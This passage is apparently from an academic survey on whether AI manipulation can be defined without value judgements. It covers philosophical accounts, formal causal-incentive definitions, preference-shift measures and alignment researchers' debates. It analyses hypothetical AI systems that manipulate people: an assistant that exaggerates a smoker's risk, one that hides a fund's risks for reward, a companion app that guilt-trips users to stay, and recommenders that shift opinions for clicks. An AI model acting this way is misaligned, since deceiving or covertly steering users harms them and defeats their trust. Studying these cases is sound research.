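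In other cases, whether reasoning is faulty depends on what the target cares about. How frightened a smoker should be depends on the medical facts, but also on how much he values a long life compared with the pleasure of smoking. An investor who wants to avoid weapons has reason to consider a fund's holdings that another investor could sensibly ignore. An observer can judge the target's reasoning by the target's own values without deciding whether those values are wise. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described some sales practices as manipulative, but Sarah Skwire objected that they had inferred manipulation from choices by poorer people that the economists thought irrational. An observer who uses an objective standard of good choice can easily make this mistake.

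Defenders of faulty-reasoning accounts reply that standards of reasoning aren't moral standards. Saying that a belief goes against the evidence criticises the belief, as one might criticise a chess move, but doesn't accuse anyone of acting wrongly. An observer can find out that the smoker's belief about his risk is false before deciding whether anyone should have misled him. Being able to identify the error without first making a moral judgment is enough to make the definition descriptive and to avoid the circularity that troubled Wood.

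The reply is convincing for beliefs but less so for some emotions. Guilt is fitting only if a person has done something wrong. An observer deciding whether the mother who wanted her son home for the holidays led him into unfitting guilt therefore has to decide whether he owed her a visit, which is a moral question. But that question is about the son's conduct, not his mother's, so the observer can still classify her influence without first judging whether it was wrong. The definition remains descriptive, but people who disagree about what children owe their parents will classify the same phone call differently.

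Noggle's influencer-relative standard avoids even this. The observer only needs to know whether the mother thought her son should feel that guilty, which is a fact about her. This is the most descriptive version of the position, and also the one that excuses the sincere racist. Klenk, too, says that the indifference view identifies manipulation without moralizing it, but that view covers only the act of manipulating. Klenk proposes a different test for *being* manipulated, which is whether an injustice, such as a violation of someone's entitlement to the truth, explains the person's behaviour in the right way. Anyone who accepts both the view and the test can say that the companion app acts manipulatively without making a moral judgement, but must make one to say that its users were manipulated.

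### Mistakes and violations

If manipulation is causing people to make mistakes, the simplest explanation of why it is bad is that mistakes are bad. Noggle (2025) gives this explanation, and it is plausible enough, since false beliefs and weak-willed choices stop people from getting what they care about.

Critics, including Cohen, doubt that mistakes are bad in the same way as manipulation. Suppose a woman misses her sister's wedding because she misreads a timetable. Now suppose she misses it because a jealous cousin convinced her it was on the following day. In both cases she makes the same mistake about the date and misses the wedding. But in the second she will probably feel that the cousin did something to her, and she may still feel that way even if she finds out in time to attend. If manipulation were bad only because the mistake is bad, it would be hard to explain why people so often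 experience it as a violation.

Noggle could reply that manipulation is the inducing of a mistake, not the mistake itself, and that it is generally worse to bring about something bad on purpose than to suffer it by accident. This is a fair answer, but it leaves out what is distinctive about the cousin, who used the woman's trust and her sound reasoning to cause her loss. Renzo's view that a manipulator makes the target's own reasoning serve his ends fits this case better, as does Mills's remark that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers".

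So Noggle's account may be right about which influences are manipulation even if the badness of mistakes is only part of what is wrong with them, because we can identify manipulation without first settling what is wrong with it. But separating these questions weakens part of the account's appeal, which was that a single standard would answer both.

The companion app complicates Renzo's explanation because no one is using the user's reasoning for their own ends, unless the app counts as serving the company's interest in keeping her online. She might still feel violated if she learned why the app pleaded with her. If that feeling is justified, being handled by a process that ignores one's reasons must be objectionable in itself, even when there is no one to resent.

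### The four test cases

The smoker is manipulated on nearly all of these accounts, even though he is healthier as a result. The assistant gives him a false belief about his risk, and he does something sensible for a bad reason, which is enough for manipulation on Renzo's account. On the indifference view, it is enough that the assistant exaggerated because exaggeration works. Noggle's standards can conflict. If the smoker had been far too relaxed about his habit, the exaggeration might raise his fear to a fitting level while making his belief less accurate. This would still be manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition if the assistant was trying to make him believe something it took to be false. If the assistant had got the figures wrong and was in some sense sincere, it would be manipulation only under the objective standard.

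In the fund case, every statement is true, but the assistant leaves out facts that bear on the choice. Noggle explicitly includes such omissions, so the woman is manipulated, and she would be even if the same selective method had steered her to the better fund. This is a clear advantage over a harm condition. The case is less straightforward for Klenk, because the fund's strong past returns are a reason to buy it, and the assistant does reveal them. If it mentions the returns only because they persuade her, it is still indifferent in Klenk's sense. But an assistant could carefully reveal every genuine reason for choosing the worse fund and suppress every reason against it. That assistant does care about revealing reasons for what it wants her to do, and those are the only reasons Klenk's wording mentions. The definition needs to cover reasons against the choice as well.

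The algebra tutor tries to give the pupil true beliefs and shows her why they are true, so it meets the standard on every version. But teachers often tell beginners that negative numbers have no square roots, knowing that this is false in more advanced mathematics. On a strict reading of Noggle's 1996 definition, that is manipulation, though he could say that the pupil learns a correct rule for the numbers she is using. If the program also awarded badges because they keep children logged in, on the indifference view the badges would count as manipulative and the algebra as teaching.

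The accounts differ on whether the companion app manipulates its users. Noggle's 1996 definition, Hanna's and Renzo's all require an intention, so on those definitions the app manipulates nobody, even if the guilt its users feel is unfitting. A defender could drop the intention requirement and keep the objective standard, and then the users' baseless guilt would be enough for manipulation. On the indifference view, an investigator could set aside the users' feelings and look at how the app selects its messages. If the records show that it kept whatever delayed people's departure, the app is manipulative, and the same would be true if its farewells held people by making them curious.

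## Formal definitions for AI systems and where values enter them

On the indifference view, an investigator can find out whether the companion app manipulates its users by reading the records of how the app selected its farewells. A company whose app holds millions of conversations a day would prefer a definition that a computer could apply. Researchers have used mathematical models of cause and effect to work out several parts of such a definition. If a computer could apply it without anyone deciding what is good for the app's users, even people who disagree about what is good for them could use it.

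### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it earns in training. It has intent if its behaviour fits a plan for getting that reward and isn't just chance. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them, and harmful to the degree that it leaves them worse off. The companion app, for example, has an incentive because longer conversations earn it more reward, and it shows intent if it sends guilt-inducing farewells whenever they would prolong the conversation.

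Carroll and colleagues regard harm as value-laden. An engineer can look up what a system is rewarded for, but to decide whether an extra hour with a chatbot harms a lonely widower, she needs a view about what makes his life go well. People who agree about everything that happened in that hour can still disagree about what is good for him.

The online abstract of Carroll and colleagues' paper proposes a definition that leaves harm out. It says that a system manipulates someone if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them, and does so intentionally and covertly. An earlier version of the paper included this definition in its text, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended it to European legislators. The final text, from October 2023, discusses the four axes but no longer combines them into a definition. The definition is still worth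 testing because other researchers have proposed ways to compute at least two of its three conditions.

### Incentives as paths in a graph

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study incentives with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a graph of an AI system's decisions, the variables they affect and the quantity the system is trained to increase, which is its utility. One of their examples is a recommender system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. Its graph contains this path:

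posts → user's opinions → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, since some posts attract clicks whatever the user's opinions are. The recommender also uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts.

The recommender has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on her opinions if changing them is a means to more clicks. Suppose its best strategy is to show her angry political posts, which get 60 clicks. Now imagine that it shows her the same posts, but she has the calmer opinions she would have had after a month of posts about gardening, and she clicks only 40 times. The difference shows that changing her opinions helped to produce the clicks. In symbols, the incentive exists if

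E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the number of clicks under the best strategy, and U(O_d) is the number if her opinions were those that some other posts d would have produced. E is the expected value, given what the recommender can observe. The inequality must hold for every strategy that is equally good at getting clicks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision through that variable to the system's utility. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, a system rewarded for clicks would have no incentive to control a user's opinions if they made no difference to how often she clicked.

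An engineer can often draw such a graph from the system's design, without deciding whether anyone's opinions are wise. But suppose the algebra tutor earns reward for each correct answer the pupil gives. Its graph contains this path:

exercises → pupil's understanding → correct answers

There is also an arrow directly from exercises to correct answers, because some exercises are easier than others. The tutor chooses exercises using a model of what the pupil already knows. This graph has the same shape as the recommender's, so a test that uses only the shape must flag both systems or neither. Measuring the strength of the incentives wouldn't distinguish them either, since a good tutor has a strong incentive to change what its pupil understands.

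Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions by training a separate model to predict what she would have clicked on with her original opinions, and rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender would still be rewarded for showing her posts she likes, but not for changing her opinions. If developers did the same to the tutor, it would be rewarded for the answers the pupil would have given before the lesson, so it would have no incentive to teach her. Developers therefore have to decide which system needs the change, and the graph doesn't help them decide.

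One could try to distinguish the two systems by adding the pupil's interests to the graph. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) extends causal influence diagrams to several agents, so the pupil could have decisions and a utility of her own. The framework also covers earlier formal models of intent and harm, and of manipulation as a pattern of strategic reasoning. But someone would have to supply numbers for how good each outcome is for the pupil. If the definition used those numbers to determine whether the tutor manipulated her, it would contain a harm condition.

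### When a system counts as intending an effect

A system may have an incentive to change people and never act on it, so the abandoned definition also requires intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intending an effect by asking what an agent would do if the effect were going to happen anyway. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb under a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella, for an inheritance. Louis intends Rufus's death because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He doesn't intend Sibella's death, since he would plant the bomb even if she were going to die anyway.

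More exactly, an agent intends to affect some variables by an action if two conditions hold. First, if those variables were guaranteed to have the values the action would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent. Second, the variables belong to a smallest set for which this is true. The second condition keeps Sibella's death from counting as intended just because it comes with Rufus's.

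Suppose a guilt-inducing farewell keeps the companion app's users for 40 seconds, a plain goodbye keeps them for 15, and guilt accounts for the whole difference. If users felt equally guilty after a plain goodbye, it would keep them just as long. The app therefore counts as intending their guilt, even if it has no thoughts about guilt. This partly answers Klenk, who argues that AI systems may produce manipulation that nobody intended, and that this may be a greater danger than people deliberately using AI to manipulate.

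Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) gives four simpler conditions. As Franklin and colleagues summarise them, a system aims at an outcome through an action if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that the action will lead to it, and benefits from it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) extends Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to side effects that an agent foresees but doesn't want. The standard legal example is a man who blows up a plane in flight to collect insurance on its cargo. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as side effects than as aims, so this kind of intent may matter more for them. Anyone who applies it has to decide how likely a side effect must be to count as intended.

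Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention compares an agent's action with a set of alternatives, and they argue that this set should sometimes include what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose a man can rescue two strangers and ruin his new shoes, or rescue one other stranger and keep the shoes dry. If he rescues the one, he counts as intending only to save a life when his action is compared with doing nothing, but as also intending to protect his shoes when it is compared with rescuing the two.

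The same thing happens in the fund case if the assistant earns reward when the woman buys the worse fund. Compared with staying silent, it intends only the sale, since she wouldn't have known about the fund's risks if it had said nothing. But balanced advice would have told her about the risks, and she wouldn't have bought the fund, so compared with that alternative the assistant also intends to keep her ignorant of them. An observer can say it intended her ignorance only by treating balanced advice as a relevant alternative, and the obvious reason to do that is that she was entitled to it.

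Intent doesn't distinguish the tutor from the companion app either. If the pupil would understand algebra anyway, a blank screen would serve the tutor's goal as well as a lesson, so the tutor intends to change her understanding. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) compares formal intention with instrumental control incentives and finds that both require the same kind of path in the graph.

One could accept this result and count all intentional influence as manipulation, although Carroll and colleagues object that this would include programs that teach maths. Developers would then not have to measure how much users notice or judge what harms them, and a regulator might tolerate the false alarms if someone reviewed them later. But a developer who trained models to avoid everything the definition covered would be training them not to teach.

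### What the covertness condition adds

Whether the tutor is covert depends on how much the pupil has to know about what it is doing. She knows that the program is trying to teach her algebra. If knowing that general purpose is enough, the tutor isn't covert, which seems right, but by that standard many advertisements aren't covert either. The covertness condition, however, refers to the specific ways in which a system tries to change people. The program may have chosen the next exercise because thousands of pupils who made the same mistake did better after it, and she knows nothing about that. If she has to understand the method in that much detail, the tutor is covert.

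A developer could measure covertness by asking users what they think a system is doing and comparing their answers with its training records. This would give a score, but someone would still have to decide how much awareness is enough. Because some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, can work openly, Franklin and colleagues suggest using covertness only as a rough indicator and watching for cases where it fails.

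Under the abandoned definition with all three conditions, the assistant manipulates the smoker if it earns reward when people quit. It exaggerates to change him, he doesn't know this, and his better health is irrelevant. If the assistant gains nothing from his quitting or from frightening him and got the figures wrong by accident, it doesn't manipulate him. In the fund case, the assistant manipulates the woman if it gains from the sale, whichever fund it steers her to. The companion app is a borderline case because its users can see the plea but not the reason for it.

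### Measuring the distance from a baseline

A different approach is to measure how far a system shifts people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list some preference changes they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag a recommender if its users' preferences develop very differently from these. They don't try to say which changes are bad.

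Their measure uses the items a user chooses while the recommender is running. It takes the value those items have for her under the preferences she developed with the recommender, and subtracts the value the same items would have had under the baseline preferences. For a single item,

distance = value under her actual preferences − value under the baseline preferences

The full measure adds this up over time and averages over what she might choose.

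Suppose a listener rates pop songs 6 and jazz 2, and a month of randomly chosen songs would reverse those ratings. One company's app plays her jazz for a month, and her ratings reverse. Another company's app plays her pop for a month, and her ratings stay the same. The baseline for measuring each app's effect could be either her original tastes or the tastes she would have had after a month of random songs.

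| App | Distance from her original tastes | Distance from her tastes after random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz app | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Pop app | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

If a distance above 3 is suspicious, the jazz app is suspicious when the baseline is the listener's original tastes, and the pop app is suspicious when the baseline is random songs, even though the apps and the listener are the same in both cases. People who choose her original tastes as the baseline treat a change in them as needing justification, while people who choose random songs treat the pop app's success in preserving her tastes as needing explanation.

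Carroll, Dragan and colleagues consider both baselines and defend neither as correct. They call original preferences a "very crude" choice, because people change naturally and nobody wants a recommender that tries to stop them. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see everything available and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they use random recommendations. But a random selection also depends on what is in the catalogue. If most of the videos on a platform promote conspiracy theories, random recommendations will show a user many of them, and the tastes she develops won't be a good baseline for natural change.

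They tested the measures on simulated users whose tastes could drift towards areas where their clicks became more predictable. A recommender that planned ahead for engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only at the next click. But when the researchers judged the same choices by the users' original preferences, the planner scored −0.08 and the short-sighted system 1.99. Training the planner to score well by both baselines as well as on engagement reduced its engagement to 5.28 and raised its score by original preferences to 6.21. So developers can train a system to stay close to a baseline, at least in a simulation designed to reward straying from it. The researchers also chose to give the three scores equal weight in training.

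*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this difficulty more generally. It models a person's values at a given moment as a parameter θ, which an AI system's actions can change. The system could then serve, for example, the person's initial values or the values they have as it acts. The paper compares eight natural accounts of what an aligned system should do and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

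A definition based on distance has the same problem with teaching as one based on a graph. A better tutor moves a pupil's understanding further from what it was, and probably further from what random exercises would have produced. The distance doesn't show whether her understanding improved.

### Protecting part of a person

Developers could remove a system's incentive to change the parts of people that seem most open to abuse, instead of limiting how much it changes people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part a "delicate state". A state is delicate if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and if deliberately changing it can easily do damage, as with a person's political beliefs. They point out that even ranking such beliefs may be unethical, so they would rather give the system no reason to influence them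 than specify which ones it should encourage.

To train a recommender this way, a developer estimates how the user's preferences would have developed under some default behaviour. The developer then rewards the recommender according to those estimated preferences, whatever it shows the user. The recommender still gets reward for showing a post she clicks because she already likes the subject, but it gets nothing extra for changing her preferences.

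Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him in. If the developers mark his position as delicate and calculate the robot's reward as if he had stayed on the path, pushing him doesn't increase the reward, so the robot goes the long way. It still responds to his actual position, so if he falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

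They also tried the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they assumed that earning loyalty with a good service is acceptable. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still drifted. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even completely random recommendations changed their preferences. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is hard to prove. When an influence acts over several steps, experiments alone also can't generally isolate the part that passes through the delicate state, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

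Unlike the shape of a graph, this method can distinguish the companion app from the tutor. The app's developers could mark users' guilt as delicate, and the tutor's developers could protect, say, the pupil's attachment to the program but not her understanding. But the distinction depends entirely on the developers' judgement that it is acceptable to influence a pupil's understanding but not a user's guilt. And an app that couldn't benefit from users' guilt might start arousing their curiosity instead, unless its developers had protected that too.

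The smoker is harder to protect. If his beliefs about the danger of smoking are delicate, the assistant has no incentive to exaggerate the danger or to inform him of it. If they aren't delicate, it may have an incentive to do either. Honest and dishonest warnings change the same belief, so protecting that belief can't remove the incentive for only the dishonest ones.

### Truth as a standard for deception

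Deception is easier to define formally than manipulation because beliefs can be checked against the facts. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, bases its formal definition on theories of how animals signal to one another. Under this definition, an AI system deceives when it induces false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. An observer can check whether the smoker's belief is false by comparing it with the medical evidence. She doesn't need to know what he would have believed without the assistant, or whether it is good for him to be afraid.

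Even so, she may have to choose how to measure falsehood. Suppose the true risk is 50%, and the assistant's exaggeration moves the smoker's estimate from 10% to 70%. He has a new false belief, but his error has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20. The assistant has deceived him if deception means causing a false belief, but not if it means making someone's beliefs less accurate.

A standard based on truth also doesn't cover everything that people call manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes false beliefs. In the fund case, every statement is true, so there is deception only if the woman ends up believing something false, such as that the fund is safe. A taste for jazz can't be false. For preferences, a formal definition needs some other standard, which is why the baseline matters.

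### Recent definitions in words

Most definitions published in 2025 and 2026 are verbal. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists manipulation among the ideas that researchers have made precise with causal models, but cites earlier work for this. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for conversations with language models, cites Carroll and colleagues and defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. This definition doesn't mention harm. The benchmark covers 15 strategies, grouped by whether they mainly distort information, exploit emotions or rely on covert strategic planning.

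*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) identifies manipulation by how hidden an influence is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it is tailored to the individual. It treats wrongness as a separate question, which depends partly on whether the influence benefits the user or serves competing incentives. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, define manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion.

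Verbal definitions are probably more practical than formal ones for language models. A music app mainly affects what people listen to, but one conversation with a chatbot can affect dozens of beliefs and feelings, and nobody could draw a reliable graph of them all. A reader can apply a verbal definition to a transcript straight away. However, readers may mean different things by "vulnerability" without realising it, while a formal definition requires engineers to specify a baseline, so they can see exactly where they disagree.

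### Which choices carry values

Anyone who builds a computable definition from these tools has to make at least some of five choices. The table shows how each choice relates to the target's values and whether someone other than the designer could make it.

| Choice | Example | Does it judge the target's values? | Could someone else make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Whether to model a pupil's confidence separately from her understanding | No | Only with technical help |
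| Protected state | Whether to protect political opinions, musical tastes or both | Not if it protects them whatever they are | Yes, the target or a legislature |
| Baseline | Original tastes or tastes after random songs | It may favour her earlier values over her later ones | Yes, the target |
| Distance | How large a change in musical taste matters as much as a small change in politics | Yes, unless the weights are her own | Yes, the target |
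| Threshold | How large a change to flag | No | Yes, a regulator or court |

If "value-free" means using no values at all, none of these choices qualifies. Switching baselines changed which of the two music apps was suspicious. That makes the choice of baseline different from a thermometer maker's choice of Celsius over Fahrenheit, which nobody calls value-laden and which never changes which of two days was hotter. Setting the threshold also requires someone to decide which mistake is worse, because a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses cases.

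Formal definitions do better if the aim is only to avoid judging the target's values. We can protect the target's political opinions, or measure how far a recommender moved them, without deciding whether they are sensible. The baseline is the weak point, because her values may change, and comparing her with her earlier self treats her old values as the standard.

Designers can keep their own values out only if somebody else makes the choices. A company could let users decide which parts of themselves to protect and what to compare them with, and a regulator could set the threshold, though the designer would still decide what options to offer. But if a user protected her political opinions, the assistant would have no incentive to correct a factual mistake on which they rested.

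None of this makes the definitions moralized. Once someone has fixed the baseline and the threshold, an observer can calculate a distance without deciding whether the influence was wrong. Leaving harm out also removes the need to quantify how well a person's life is going, but the definitions still require a baseline, as does the counterfactual account of harm.

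## Can manipulation be told from explanation without using values?

Someone who explains something well changes another person's mind on purpose, so several of the formal tests failed to distinguish the algebra tutor from systems that manipulate people. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that a better test would help, because he thinks people have to use some of their own values to separate manipulation from explanation.

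### How explaining resembles manipulating

Suppose an AI system explains an operation to a patient, and its only aim is to help her. It has much more information than she does, so it simplifies. It leaves out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, stresses the points that will help her understand, and plays down whatever would confuse her. Armstrong points out that a clever manipulator would do all of this too.

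Requiring an AI to tell the truth doesn't separate manipulation from explanation, as the fund case showed. Armstrong adds that someone can manipulate people while telling them the whole truth, by choosing the order in which they hear it. The remaining difference seems to be that the patient understands her situation better after an explanation. But understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards a system for improving it gives the system a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in the patient. Armstrong describes this as rewarding the AI for manipulating people. He also notes that this approach judges manipulation by its result, while people usually judge it by its means.

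The step about rewards proves less than it seems to. A commenter asked Armstrong whether teachers manipulate their students, since they also aim to make people understand. The real danger is a bad measure of understanding. A system rewarded whenever patients said they understood might learn to make them feel confident, whether or not they understood.

Armstrong's point about selection is harder to answer. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) is about AI systems that are corrigible, which roughly means that they help the user and keep him in control. Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't look at every photo, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting the best pictures of him on top. A representative selection would be fairer.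 But if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also cares about flattery, it is no longer clear what the photos should represent.

The problem gets worse if the billionaire decides to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could draw his attention to administrative costs, to animals or to people in his own country. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas about charity, and each would probably lead him to give to a different charity.

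Armstrong thinks an AI system could learn to avoid threats, slanted information and emotional abuse, and that banning such extreme practices is worthwhile for less capable systems. But a ban would protect nobody from a system that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. He concludes that a developer would have to compare what the system led the person to believe or value with some ideal version of that outcome, which means working out what the person's values really are.

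### Does it follow that nobody can define manipulation?

One commenter replied to Armstrong that failed attempts to define manipulation don't show that no definition exists. The commenter thought it plausible that people could in principle specify manipulation, as they could most human concepts, but also plausible that the specification would be too complicated to grasp or that the word covers several conflicting ideas. This is a fair reply to a claim that a definition is impossible, but it doesn't give developers one they can use.

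Another commenter argued that understanding isn't so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination, so people rely partly on their values when they decide which teaching is acceptable. These claims are compatible, because a biology exam can measure quite accurately how well a girl understands evolution, and her parents may still object to what the lessons did to her faith. Armstrong thinks greater understanding tends to change people's values, for instance by making people more individualist and less attached to traditional practices. He likes those changes, but he can see why others wouldn't.

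The same commenter suggested defining what a system may do instead of what it may not. In computer security, allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than blocking only what is on a banned list. A developer could similarly define explanation and allow only that. Armstrong agrees that explanation can probably be defined, but he isn't confident about "explanation with no manipulation", because something can meet a definition of explanation and still steer people. The approach looks promising for the algebra tutor, because a developer could list the permitted lessons and teaching methods. It would help less with the billionaire who wants to learn about charities, because each lesson the valet could give is a real explanation of something.

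Commenters also disagreed about whether appealing to truth could distinguish manipulation from explanation without using values. If facts don't depend on anyone's values, perhaps a system could choose which facts to share by a neutral rule, such as telling people whatever would surprise them most. But nobody has time to learn everything, so any rule for choosing facts favours some purposes over others. Choosing by surprise would serve a bored reader better than a patient who needs to know about an ordinary risk.

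A commenter also suggested testing a person's understanding by how well she can predict what will happen, and thought this might catch manipulation that works through false beliefs. The test would be less useful against a system that played on conflicts between her own desires, because her predictions could still be excellent. Such a system might, for example, repeatedly draw her attention to her ambition and never to her wish for a quiet life.

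### When true information makes a choice worse

One commenter gave a numerical example to show that better understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation. A woman choosing between two options expects a return of 1 from A and 2 from B. She is too optimistic about both, because A returns 1/2 on average and B returns 2/3. But she ranks them correctly, so she chooses B.

Someone now shows her many true results for B and none for A. She correctly lowers her estimate for B to 2/3. She still expects 1 from A, so she switches to A.

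| | Expects from A | Expects from B | Chooses | Really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| After | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

She has lost 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, yet her estimates are more accurate overall. Before, they were wrong by 1/2 and 4/3, a total of 11/6, and now the total error is only 1/2. She even thinks she has gained 1/3, because she believes she switched from an option worth 2/3 to one worth 1.

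If she could keep choosing, she would soon find A disappointing and go back to B. The loss is more serious when she chooses only once, as people often do with a pension.

The example is also a problem for a proposal that systems should choose facts by how valuable they would be to the person. By her own beliefs, learning the truth about an option can never be expected to hurt her, because she will switch only if switching looks better. Suppose her uncertainty about each option follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the original example. Then learning the true value of either A or B is worth about 0.08 to her in advance. But only someone who already knows the true values can tell that learning about A would have done no harm, while learning about B leaves her worse off by 1/6.

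If explanation differs from manipulation by improving understanding, the woman received an explanation. If deception requires a new false belief, she was not deceived. Her case meets a harm condition, because she ends up 1/6 worse off. Under the hidden-influence definition, the answer depends on how easily she could notice that nobody showed her any results for A. To apply a moralized definition, we would have to judge whether she was entitled to see them.

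The commenter said that showing her these results would be manipulation if the person did it intentionally. Suppose a scientist has tested only option B and publishes what she found. The woman reads the paper, switches to A and loses 1/6. The scientist hasn't manipulated her. Now suppose a salesman who earns a commission on A has the results for both options and shows her only the ones for B. She gets the same information and has the same loss, but this is manipulation in the ordinary sense.

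An observer could tell the two apart by finding out what the salesman would have done if the results for B had been good. If he would have hidden them, he chose what to show for its effect on her decision. The observer doesn't need to decide whether A or B is better for her, or whether the salesman acted wrongly. So knowing the salesman's intention helps to distinguish manipulation from explanation, which Armstrong thought could be done only by using values.

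### Asking what the AI is trying to achieve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar reply to *The limits of corrigibility*. If an AI system talks to him in order to make him value something, he can ask what it is trying to achieve. If it admits its aim, he can tell it to stop. If it hides its aim, he can ask related questions until its answers contradict each other. To avoid this, the system would have to construct an elaborate set of lies, and Christiano thinks there is a clear difference between doing that and being honest.

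Armstrong replied that an AI helping the billionaire could say, without lying, that it wanted to let him write his will as well as he could. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, described a case with no bad motive. An AI system thinks a user should consider changing one of his values, says so, and offers him the best arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make them clear also make them very convincing. The user could ask as many questions as he liked, get honest answers, and still end up with a value he shouldn't have adopted.

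Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants a system that changes people's values only in ways they want, and he doesn't expect it to prevent every moral error. It seems right to call Wei Dai's case a mistake rather than manipulation. But Christiano's test would protect users less than it appears to, because each small mistake changes the person who judges the next conversation, and Wei Dai worries that the mistakes could add up.

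Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, would judge the charity lesson by the AI's motive. Under this test, the AI may encourage the billionaire to think about administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because this would make the charities easier for it to compare. Ideally, it would also describe the other approaches that might convince him and ask which he prefers. The test avoids deciding what the billionaire ought to value, but it requires a way to find out an AI system's motives, a problem Shah considered tractable but unsolved.

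### Is the everyday concept confused?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) gives a different reason for pessimism. He wants what some alignment researchers call a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition so exact that a very capable AI system couldn't satisfy it while defeating its purpose. He guesses that no such definition exists, or at least none that would help.

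According to Byrnes, people ordinarily think of a person's wants as starting with that person, with no earlier cause. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the action back past Ahmed to what Bob wanted, so they say Bob manipulated Ahmed.

But all wants have causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food, and someone who learns this may feel slightly less in control of what she eats. On the everyday view of agency, each cause she discovers takes away a little of her agency. An AI system that understood her very well would see causes behind every choice she made, including its own influence and everyone else's. The system would then find it hard to make sense of the question of whether a decision was really hers.

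Byrnes thinks it doesn't help that people reserve the word "manipulation" for influence they dislike. He points out that one book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but nobody puts "manipulate" in the title of such a book. An AI system could similarly want to avoid manipulation and tell itself that whatever it did was helpful advice.

Several commenters thought he had given too much importance to free will. One described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, the influencer says something false or incomplete, which predictably gives the listener a wrong belief, and the listener acts on it in a way that suits the influencer. Another thought an action could have causes and still be free, if it was best explained by the person's own psychology and not by someone else's scheming.

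These replies are convincing, but they work best when the target ends up with a false belief. Most definitions of manipulation that philosophers defend don't refer to uncaused choices, and a judge can tell a forged signature from a real one without believing that either lacked a cause. But if an AI system changes what someone wants most deeply, she may not be wrong about any fact. Byrnes replied that he raised free will mainly to get readers to take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. People can be sure that socks exist without being able to define a sock, but he thinks they shouldn't be as sure about manipulation. The rest of his case depends on whether any proposed definition works.

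### Comparing the person with how she would otherwise be

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whose 80,000 Hours profile gives corrigibility as his main subject, proposed a stopgap in 2024. He compares a person's likely values, given what the AI system does, with what they would be if it did nothing. Similarity is 1 if the two sets of likely values are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. His formula can be written as

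manipulation = (1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1

Loss of power is how much less able the person is to get what she might want than if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a conversation about the history of philosophy causes zero loss of power but changes her values enough to lower similarity to 0.8. The score is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. The score would also be 0.25 if the system brainwashed her, causing zero loss of power and changing her values to the same extent.

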